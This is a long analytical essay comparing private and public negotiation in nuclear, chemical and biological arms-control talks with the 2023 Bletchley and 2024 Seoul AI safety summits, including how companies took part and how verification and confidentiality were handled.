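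None of this changed the treaty's central division. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a device before 1967, and required all other parties to renounce such weapons. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said on the day the draft was submitted that the issue was no longer whether some countries had nuclear weapons while others did not. The committee's non-nuclear members could bargain only over what they would receive for accepting this division. India, which took part in the committee's debates from the start, never signed the treaty.

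The Senate was more closely involved in these talks than in the ones in Moscow. Minutes of one plenary meeting kept by the United Nations list J. O. Pastore, one of the senators Kennedy had set out to reassure in 1963, as a member of the American delegation. According to the arms-control agency's history, Congress had some influence on whether the treaty included inspections at all. A negotiator who brings in a future ratifier gives up some secrecy but is less likely to agree to a deal that then fails to be ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

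### SALT: a delegation and a back channel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, had fewer parties and more levels of secrecy. They opened in November 1969 with large delegations on both sides, which included military officers and technical specialists. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms-control agency, led the US delegation, and Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet one. The talks soon deadlocked because the Soviets wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors and radars that defend against missiles, while the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles as well.

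Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took up the problem with Dobrynin early in 1971. Their back channel produced a joint announcement on 20 May that the two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Smith learned of the back channel only shortly before the announcement.

The formula broke the deadlock but left open whether the measures would cover missiles on submarines. American defence officials wanted them covered, because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly and the United States was building none, so a freeze without them would have let the Soviet force keep growing. For months afterwards Smith's delegation pressed to include them, although Kissinger had already indicated to Dobrynin that Washington could accept a freeze with or without them.

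Kissinger also settled the matter in private, flying secretly to Moscow in April 1972 and returning with a Soviet paper that accepted high limits on submarine missiles. The final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. According to a summary reproduced by Aerospace Corporation (2021), either side could add launchers above its baseline only to replace older ones, which it had to dismantle. The Soviet baseline was 740, so the Soviet Union would have to give up 210 older launchers to reach 950. At the Moscow summit that May, the leaders and a few aides were still arguing over which older boats and missiles counted, while most of their specialists waited in Helsinki.

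Kissinger and Dobrynin linked defensive and offensive limits in a few months, after the delegations had failed to do so for more than a year. But the damage came from Kissinger hiding the talks from his own side, which the bargain with Moscow did not require. A submarine specialist sworn to secrecy could have told him that the May formula had a gap. Congress later approved the offensive agreement with an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson, who objected to the unequal numbers and wanted any future treaty to hold both countries to equal levels.

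### Three kinds of statement, and a private commission

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles on 26 May 1972. Both were short for what they covered, and the negotiators handled many details in separate statements, which the other side had accepted to varying degrees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) sets out the statements attached to the ABM Treaty.

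The heads of both delegations initialled each agreed statement. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. According to NTI's summary, Agreed Statement C required the two sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. If they had been closer, a country might have joined them into the beginnings of a national defence.

A common understanding was less formal: one delegation stated its interpretation, the other said it agreed, and the delegations recorded the exchange without initialing it. For example, the treaty prohibited mobile land-based ABM systems, and the Americans asked whether this ruled out any launcher or radar that was not permanent and fixed. In April 1972 the Soviet delegation replied that there was a "general common understanding on this matter".

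In a unilateral statement, one party recorded a position that the other had not accepted. The Soviet Union declared that if America's NATO allies increased their number of modern submarines, it would have the right to a corresponding increase. The United States rejected the claim. It also made unilateral statements of its own, with poor results. When the two sides could not agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, the United States announced the definition it would apply. The Soviet Union, which had never agreed to that definition, later deployed a missile that American critics considered too large under it. A unilateral statement can put the other side on notice, but it can also lead legislators at home to believe wrongly that a gap in the treaty has been filled.

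Disputes that arose after signature went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty created. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who usually met in Geneva with small staffs. Under the commission's 1973 regulations, its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. It worked out procedures for dismantling old launchers and heard complaints about compliance. Soviet officials, for instance, objected to shelters that American crews had put up over missile silos during construction, because the shelters hid the work from satellites.

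Privacy let each government raise suspicions without publicly accusing the other, and answer them with technical detail it would not have given a newspaper. It also kept outsiders from judging whether a complaint had been resolved or dropped. The State Department published a summary of the main complaints in 1978, when it needed support for a second SALT treaty. The commission lasted as long as the ABM Treaty. In 1997 it still served the United States and four successors to the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*.

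### The suppliers' meetings in London

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This alarmed governments that sold nuclear equipment, because one lenient seller could undo the caution of the others. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes Kissinger, then secretary of state, as slightly reluctant but highly influential in bringing the suppliers together. He worried about proliferation and wanted to stop American officials from "charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

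Seven states began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. At first they kept the meetings secret, which suited France because it had not signed the non-proliferation treaty and did not want to appear to be giving up an independent policy. The group needed France, a major nuclear exporter that could have made the sales its competitors refused.

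The main dispute was over how much a buyer should open to inspection. Vest (1975) reported in *Memorandum from George S. Vest to Secretary of State* that some suppliers at the September meeting wanted buyers to place all their nuclear facilities under inspection, while others would require it only for what they themselves had sold. If a country bought one reactor and built a second by itself, inspectors would visit both under the stricter rule but only the first under the looser one.

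The seven finished their guidelines that November. According to a summary by the Wilson Center, a research institute that posts declassified papers, suppliers would export items on a "trigger list" only under IAEA inspection. They would also require physical security and a promise from the buyer not to make explosives, and would show restraint in selling sensitive technology such as enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines left out the stricter rule on inspection. The group worked by consensus, so any member could veto a proposal.

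That problem remained as the group grew. By April 1977 it had 15 members, from both sides of the Cold War. NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British file, describes a joint British and Soviet proposal to require inspection of a buyer's whole fuel cycle. Most delegations supported it, but the French did not, and the group postponed its main decisions. Publication was just as slow. According to the Wilson Center's *London Embassy telegram 18324 to State Department* (1976), the members had agreed in November 1976 to postpone it until after their next meeting. In January 1978 the suppliers sent the guidelines to the IAEA, which circulated them to its members the following month.

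Many developing countries objected that they had no seat in a group that set rules on what they could buy, and some called it a cartel. Those that had joined the non-proliferation treaty could also cite the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which the Americans had accepted from the Soviet draft in 1967. They had already opened all their facilities to inspectors in return for that promise, and now the suppliers were adding restrictions. A country outside the treaty could still buy a reactor and keep the rest of its programme closed to inspectors.

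The suppliers replied that they had made no treaty and imposed no obligations on anyone else. Each government had written separately to the IAEA to announce its own export policy, as any seller may. They added that the guidelines were aimed at nuclear explosives and that common standards stopped exporters from competing by weakening safeguards. The legal argument was sound, but the answer was less convincing as a description of the market, because a buyer refused by all 15 had almost nowhere else to go. Publication at least let buyers argue about the actual wording, which they could not do for more than two years after the seven agreed on it.

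### Conditions that made privacy workable

Privacy worked best in these cases where a few governments controlled nearly everything they were bargaining about. Two or three states owned most of the world's nuclear weapons, so a treaty they accepted could have an effect even if other states stayed out. These governments also controlled the weapons directly. Khrushchev needed no company's consent to promise an end to atmospheric tests, and neither did Kennedy once the Senate had voted. Nuclear exports were a partial exception because private manufacturers made some of the equipment, but governments could refuse them export licences. Negotiators working on chemical weapons in the following years had to deal with a much larger private industry.

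The parties could also check the main promises from outside. Aircraft could pick up debris from an atmospheric explosion, and satellites could count missile silos and watch submarines under construction. In the ABM Treaty, each side agreed to verify compliance by its own "national technical means" and not to interfere with the other's. A senator who had been shut out of the talks did not have to trust Kissinger's account of Soviet intentions, because the intelligence agencies could tell him how many launchers existed. Relying on these checks also limited what could go into an agreement. Negotiators set ceilings on launchers, which satellites could see, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

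The test ban, the non-proliferation treaty and the ABM Treaty all had to go to the Senate for a vote, and their texts were public. Negotiators who expected that vote wrote clauses they could defend, as Ball's worry about withdrawal shows. The London guidelines did not need ratification in any country, and the suppliers could delay publication for as long as they agreed to.

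## Chemical and biological weapons talks with industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make dyes and inks, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. A ban would have been easy to evade without inspections of commercial plants, but inspections could expose trade secrets, so diplomats wanted the chemical industry's help before they finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*. Its negotiations are the closest historical precedent for bringing companies into talks on a dangerous technology, although the companies took part only as advisers.

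### How the Geneva conference worked

States negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The conference had 40 members, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990). It decided by consensus, even on who could attend, and in 1989 an Arab member vetoed Israel's request to join the committee on chemical weapons. The public could watch the plenary meetings, but the committee negotiated in private. Private organisations could write to the conference, whose secretariat kept their letters and gave delegations copies on request.

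The committee worked from a rolling text, a draft treaty that it updated at every session. If delegations disagreed on a clause, the draft could include the competing versions in square brackets, with reservations in footnotes. New wording usually began in an informal paper, moved to an appendix of ideas that needed more work and later entered the main draft. Each year the committee attached the text to its report, which went to the UN General Assembly. Outsiders could not hear the arguments, but they could see which clauses were still in dispute, which had not been possible with the secret SALT drafts.

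Forty delegations were too many to draft a clause together, so the chairman gave hard questions to smaller groups, each led by a diplomat called a "friend of the chair". The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) names the friends for the final year. An Indian diplomat took legal questions, a Brazilian took trade and economic cooperation, and Graham Cooper of Britain took the lists of chemicals. In June 1992 the committee agreed to a tighter arrangement proposed by its chairman, Adolf von Wagner of Germany. Each open question now had a leader and at least two "main advocates", who came from opposing camps on the most disputed questions. Sweden's ambassador, for instance, led the talks on inspecting industry, with the ambassadors of Iran and the Netherlands as advocates.

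Less than two weeks later Wagner issued a complete draft without brackets, settling the remaining disputes himself. He revised it in August after governments had studied it. Mexico complained that real negotiation had stopped with the second version of his text so that the committee could keep to its timetable. Cuba disliked parts of the draft but said it would not break the consensus. Another delegation refused to join in recommending the text but promised not to block it. Consensus in Geneva therefore required only that nobody block the treaty.

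### How companies entered the talks

The chemical industry took little interest until 1986 or 1987, when the talks sped up and a treaty suddenly looked possible. In October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made around 90 per cent of American chemicals, announced its conditional support. The association wanted protection for confidential business information, opposed any expansion of the planned routine inspections, and warned that no routine system would be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions.

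From then on, industry representatives regularly met negotiators in Geneva. In June 1989, American, Canadian, Australian, European and Japanese associations spent a week there, meeting among themselves and with delegations. They advised on how plants could report data, how inspectors should behave on site and how the future inspectorate should handle secrets. Diplomats had few other places to get such advice. Bernauer adds that talking to the industry early could also remove a source of opposition before national parliaments voted. Governments were thus working on domestic ratification, which Putnam calls Level II, while they were still bargaining with each other at Level I.

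The largest of these meetings was in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. The American secretary of state, James Baker, had announced it in March as a conference on the trade in weapons ingredients. Many non-aligned states considered export controls discriminatory and feared that rich countries would use the conference to promote them. In August a group of these states warned that the conference must not compete with the Geneva talks. By then Australia, the host, had restated its aim as support for the treaty.

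Bernauer counted 66 states at the conference, while a press release by Australian prime minister Hawke (1989) gives 65 governments. The industry delegates represented 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. They made their first collective promise to work with governments towards a complete ban and asked for a treaty that would protect "the free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals", which many developing countries also wanted.

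The conference produced no treaty text, but companies promised to take some action themselves. The American association announced a voluntary programme under which 175 firms would review their export procedures and report suspicious orders to the government. The industry also planned a permanent forum in Geneva to advise negotiators. Its motives were probably mixed. The Los Angeles Times linked the spread of chemical weapons over the previous decade to private sales, and European firms had recently been accused of helping Libya. A treaty could help clear the industry's name, and companies that expected one anyway had good reason to influence its details.

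### Trial inspections

Negotiators also tested their draft procedures in real plants. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) had tried to work out what staff and resources an international inspectorate would need. It found resources the hardest to estimate without trial inspections of existing facilities. Australia had already reported on a trial inspection at a chemical plant in June 1986, according to a catalogue kept by CBW Events. Other countries, including Yugoslavia, West Germany, Switzerland and Spain, later sent the conference their own reports. In these national trials, a government had its own officials or experts play the international inspectors, while plant staff tried to answer their questions without giving away secrets.

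Greco (1991) writes in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that several of the reports concluded that disputes over confidentiality were much easier to solve when inspectors and plant staff cooperated. Britain went further and held four trials at military facilities, where its inspectors could enter only some of the buildings, chosen at random. The British government concluded that inspectors could check even a site that stored nuclear weapons without learning its secrets.

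The trials were better at testing whether a site could protect itself than whether inspectors could detect cheating, because each government was checking sites on its own territory, normally with the owner's cooperation, and nobody was seriously trying to hide a weapons programme. The trials were still useful to companies, since a plant manager who had seen inspectors at work could tell the negotiators which questions touched on real secrets and which were only a nuisance.

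### What companies asked for and what they obtained

Protection for business information was the industry's main demand, and the treaty has an annex on it. France proposed this Confidentiality Annex in 1989, and most of its central rules were already in the draft that Greco analysed two years later. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general of the inspectorate judges that its release could do harm. Inspectors may collect only the information they need for their task. Every employee of the inspectorate signs a secrecy agreement, which under the final treaty lasts for five years after the job ends. The director-general can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution.

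The annex gives these rights to states. Greco noted that it did not mention proposals from companies about their own information. A company has to ask its government to get a document classified, and it cannot bring a claim under the treaty if one of its secrets leaks. A special commission hears disputes over leaks, but only between states or between a state and the organisation. The organisation is not liable for what its staff disclose.

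On the reach of inspections, companies got less than they wanted. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules:

- **Schedule 1** covers warfare agents and their closest ingredients, which have almost no commercial use.
- **Schedule 2** covers riskier chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics.

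The European federation, CEFIC, wanted a proposed extra set of inspections to check only for secret production of Schedule 1 chemicals. Most Western governments wanted these inspections to cover the other schedules as well. The final treaty lets inspectors visit large producers of Schedule 3 chemicals and many plants that make unscheduled chemicals.

The industry had more success with the rules for inspectors once they were on site. It had strongly supported written agreements fixing in advance what inspectors could see at each plant. Critics thought these too expensive, and Sweden proposed dropping them. The treaty kept them mainly for Schedule 2 plants, where visits are the most thorough. Negotiators also limited the physical area of inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), written by Wagner, explains that companies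 would declare a whole "plant site" but that inspectors would concentrate on the relevant "plant" within it. The distinction matters because a large chemical works can contain dozens of plants, and only one of them may handle a listed substance.

### How managed access protects a trade secret

Besides routine visits, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which one state demands that inspectors visit a particular site in another. Cooper (1990) recalled in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators first thought of them as a rather dramatic last resort. In 1984 the United States proposed that the accused state should have no right to refuse, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted. Governments then began to worry about their own sites, and by 1991 some American officials wanted a limited right of refusal to protect military secrets.

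Managed access was the compromise. The accused state must let the inspectors in, but it may control what they see inside, provided that it does what it reasonably can to show that it is not breaking the treaty. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company makes a pesticide with a secret catalyst, and a foreign government suspects the site of making nerve agent. The inspection would go roughly like this:

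1. **Request.** The foreign government asks for an inspection and can hold back the site's location until 12 hours before the inspectors land. A council of member states has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It needs a three-quarters majority, and it may act only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
2. **Preparation.** The accused state normally has up to 48 hours before it must give access, and 120 in difficult cases. The company's staff lock away the papers that describe the catalyst, log off their computers and cover the display that shows the reactor's temperature. Meanwhile officials record the vehicles leaving the site, so that nobody can quietly drive the evidence away.
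3. **Bargaining over access.** The company tells its government's escorts which rooms are sensitive, and the escorts negotiate with the inspectors. Indian guidance for such escorts, issued by the National Authority CWC, lists protecting the plant's confidential information among their duties.
4. **Random selection.** If the site has 40 buildings, the two sides may agree that the inspectors will enter 10 of their own choosing. The company cannot steer them away from a particular building. If 3 of the 40 contained banned work, the inspectors would have about a 59 per cent chance of entering at least one of them.
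5. **Sampling.** Plant staff take a sample from the reactor while the inspectors watch. The team may have to limit its analysis to whether the sample contains listed chemicals or the substances they break down into. The result then shows whether nerve agent is present but does not identify the catalyst.
6. **Alternatives.** If the escorts keep the team out of the catalyst store, they must try to answer the suspicion in another way. They might let a single inspector look inside, or show that the room has no ventilation suitable for making nerve agent.
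7. **Report.** The accused state sees a draft of the report and can ask that confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons stay within the inspectorate.

The procedure narrows the inspection to a question the team can answer without learning how the company makes its product. Its weakness is that inspectors can't tell whether a sheet over a control panel hides a trade secret or a crime. They have to judge whether the alternatives they are offered are good enough, and the states on the council then have to decide how to interpret their report.

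Nobody knows how well this works against a determined cheat, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. At a Washington workshop five years after the treaty entered into force, specialists were still drawing lessons from the British trials (Tucker, ed., 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Routine inspections have a much longer record. By mid-June 1999 the inspectorate had carried out more than 500 inspections, 120 of them at commercial plants.

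### The biological weapons protocol

Governments tried to repeat this success with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but provided no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, again in Geneva, with a rolling text and friends of the chair. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had led the talks on the chemical treaty's executive council. By 2001 the rolling text ran to 343 pages and was full of brackets. Tóth therefore wrote a 218-page compromise, much as Wagner had done in 1992. According to NTI, its main elements required states to declare the facilities that could most easily make weapons, accept randomly selected visits to check the declarations, and submit to investigations if another state accused them of cheating.

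On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that no changes could make it acceptable. The Acronym Institute reported that many of those present were shocked that the United States rejected any legally binding protocol, not just this draft. The other governments decided not to finish the protocol without Washington (Rissanen, 2001, *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*). In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process itself, and the treaty's review conference broke up on its last day (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

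American drug companies had opposed much of the plan for years. Their trade association, PhRMA, was more willing to accept investigations of specific accusations than routine or random visits to companies not under suspicion. Biotechnology firms had a particular reason to fear sampling, because a competitor who obtained a few cells from a fermenter could grow an organism that a firm had spent years developing. Companies also feared that the public would associate them with germ warfare simply because inspectors had visited.

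Mahley's statement, which the State Department published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), repeated some of these concerns. He said that even a plant's layout or capacity could reveal how efficiently it worked or how large its market was. A company that covered up its equipment to protect itself might look guilty. But he spent more time on reasons that had little to do with business:

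- Inspections would not catch cheats. Few plants made the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and those plants were easy to recognise. By contrast, thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant to biological weapons, and their number and locations kept changing.
- Declarations and visits could expose the American programme of defence against biological attack, which Mahley described as the largest of any country in the talks.
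- Some states wanted existing export controls to end once the protocol took effect, which the United States refused to consider.

Commentators disagreed about how far industry was responsible. Those who blamed the drug companies could point out that Washington had long pressed to limit visits and that Mahley listed business information among the main risks. But Mahley had ruled out any amendment, even though stronger rules on managed access might have protected trade secrets, which suggests that they were not the main obstacle. European governments with large drug industries were also willing to accept the text. The American government had its own secrets to protect from inspectors. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one that had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts.

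The protocol might have failed even with American support, because other states were holding out over export controls. James Leonard, a former American arms-control negotiator, testified at a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security, according to the published hearing record, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). This evidence suggests that the industry's opposition made the protocol easier to reject and gave officials arguments against it, but it does not show that the companies could have stopped an administration that wanted the protocol.

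### How the chemical treaty bound companies

In both negotiations, companies influenced the talks through governments. The chemical associations had no vote in Geneva, and delegations could ignore their advice, as most Western governments did when CEFIC asked for narrower inspections. The companies also did not sign the treaty, whereas some AI developers have signed texts alongside governments. The ban applies to companies only through national law. If inspectors find nerve agent in a private factory, the host state must answer to the treaty's other members, and its courts can punish the company.

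This arrangement gave companies a second chance to influence the rules when legislatures took up the treaty. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied the U.S. Senate to approve it. Members had to restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, so American exporters could lose customers if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

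In the 1998 implementing law, Congress then weakened some of what the negotiators had agreed. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives states no right to refuse. It also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, which protects American companies' secrets but makes it harder for other states to confirm a disputed result independently.

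## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

AI companies joined talks with governments within a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas chemical companies had advised governments on their treaty for years without taking part in the negotiations. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted AI executives and delegates from 27 other governments at Bletchley Park. Six months later, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a separate text that included a deadline.

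### Who attended

Rishi Sunak's government meant the Bletchley meeting to be small. Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, planned for about 100 people, partly because the house could not hold many more, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). About 150 came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 governments besides Britain's, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and seven international organisations. These 120 governments and organisations shared about 150 places, so most can have sent only one person.

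The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists two rounds of four roundtables on the first day. One round covered the risks of misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of control and harm to society. The other covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Journalists could not attend the roundtables. Four of the eight chairs held government posts and four came from research institutes or non-profit bodies, so no company executive chaired a discussion.

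On the second day, Sunak held two sessions with a smaller group while Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, met other ministers. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), the plan was for governments and international bodies to first discuss priorities for the next five years, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Company heads, academics and civil society would then come in to discuss how states might test AI models before release. The group's text on testing names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The other 18 of the 28 countries at the summit, including India, Brazil and all three African countries, had no part in it.

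### China's place

The invitation to China divided Sunak's party. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October, quoted by MR Online, that there could be no serious AI strategy without trying to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers".

China took a full part in the first day. It joined the summit's declaration, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. Whether China took part in the second day is less clear. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not suit China. The Chinese delegate, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, did not appear in the group photograph, and when a journalist asked Sunak why China had been left out, he did not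 answer directly. The next day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023), Wu's ministry announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. A British spokesperson declined to comment.

Two meetings ran in parallel that day, so Wu may have sat with Donelan's ministers rather than with Sunak's group. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports that reading, since the Seoul organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China did not back the text on testing, and its ministry would not say why. Although the summit was among the most heavily reported diplomatic events of that autumn, outsiders could not confirm from British records whether China, one of the two leading AI powers, was in Sunak's meeting.

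### The organisers' reasons and the critics' objections

Clifford told UKTN (2023) that the government was not trying to "pull up the drawbridge", and that it needed the companies building potentially dangerous systems at the summit so that it could scrutinise them. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives another reason for the small number of guests, which is that they should already have done some thinking on the subject. Others could contribute at earlier events hosted by the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

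These are good reasons for inviting developers and keeping the list short, but they do not explain who got the remaining places. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the guest list includes no unions. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society guests were American or British. Roughly three-quarters of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list come from those two countries.

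TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) also records Marda's second complaint, that the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Inviting more people would not have helped with that, because governments had agreed the declaration before the roundtables began and the text on testing belonged to a smaller group. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute went further and accused industry of capturing the whole conversation, though she welcomed the late addition of nearer-term harms to the agenda. Connor Leahy, who runs the safety company Conjecture and is a critic of the large developers, praised the quality of the discussions and saw the summit as groundwork for policy that others would make elsewhere.

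### Four texts and who stood behind them

| Text | Who stood behind it | Companies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Not parties | Joined |
| Roundtable chairs' summaries | Britain as host, after discussing the points with each roundtable's chair | In the discussions, but unnamed | A Chinese scientist chaired one roundtable |
| Chair's statement on safety testing | Britain as host, describing what ten countries, the EU and ten companies had accepted | Ten named | Not named |
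| Chair's summary of the whole summit | Britain as host | Seven named, as having published safety policies | Named for its own AI governance initiative and framework |

Britain announced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* as the summit opened, so the closed talks there cannot have changed it. The declaration says that developers of frontier AI, none of which signed it, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and it encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities.

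Sunak presented the text on testing as a landmark agreement with the companies, but its wording is weaker than that. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Developers have a responsibility to carry out safety tests, but no named company undertakes to give a model to a government. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), issued the same day, describes a stronger agreement, in which countries and companies agreed to state-led testing before release and the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. The UK government's press release (2023) called the outcome a "ground-breaking plan". A company that later refused access and a minister who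 demanded it could therefore each cite a British document in support.

Sunak also did not explain what the November testing agreement added to the early or priority access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain in June. Nor did he say whether testers would receive a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) or only be able to send it questions. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin said he thought the summit had moved the world forward, but that both the declaration and the testing agreement gave little detail.

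### The roundtable on loss of control

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the first-day roundtable on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The published record, six short points in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), names nobody else. According to the summary, current models posed no threat to humanity's survival, but participants lacked the evidence to rule out such a threat from future ones. They also did not know whether developers could ever build systems that substantially escape human control. The summary suggests that near-term action might include "potentially even a pause in" some aspects of frontier development.

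The host government reported on its website the same day, without naming speakers, that delegates from governments and companies had discussed a pause. It also reported the main objection, that a pause would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it. Because the reporting was unattributed, a minister or executive who would never have proposed a pause at a press conference could raise one at the roundtable without risk.

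But a reader cannot tell whether one academic raised the idea of a pause or several company heads agreed with it, or who opposed it. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether a pause was a realistic possibility in 2023. The sentence on existential risk may record a common view, or it may combine the positions of two camps that disagreed. According to the summary of a neighbouring roundtable, Marietje Schaake's group on AI in society concluded that known frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy". Either the two groups disagreed about current models or they used the word "existential" differently, and the document doesn't show which.

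Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the developer Inflection AI, told reporters at Bletchley that he saw no evidence of catastrophic harm from models of GPT-4's size, but that the industry might have to consider a pause within about five years. The roundtable summary contains a similar view, but nobody can be held to it. Because Suleyman spoke under his own name, anyone can quote his statement back to him in 2028.

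On the second day, Britain listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up, including putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, testing models early in training, and requiring developers to prove some models safe before release. A pause is not among them. Because the list is also unattributed, outsiders cannot know whether someone objected to including a pause or whether it was left out by accident between one set of notes and the next. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (2023) shows how a small change would have helped. It attributes a worry about faked videos in elections to "some ministers", which protects the individuals but tells readers that officials, not campaigners or companies, raised the concern.

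### Two sets of promises in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders and selected companies met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the summit's main declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same governments had been named in the Bletchley statement on testing, as a small group within that summit. The ministers' statement had wider support, from 27 countries and the EU, but not from China, according to the law firm Freshfields. It set the aim of developing shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in France.

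An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the Bletchley countries had agreed to support, published its interim report on AI risks as the Seoul summit opened, six months after Bletchley. By then, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced that they would follow Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes.

The companies' promises went into a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments announced but did not sign. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute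 of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Several of the sixteen had already made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the French summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI is then not supposed to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

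The commitments give the companies considerable discretion. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They can withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The public commitments therefore provide for private disclosure to a company's home government, but give no equivalent claim to other countries that use its models.

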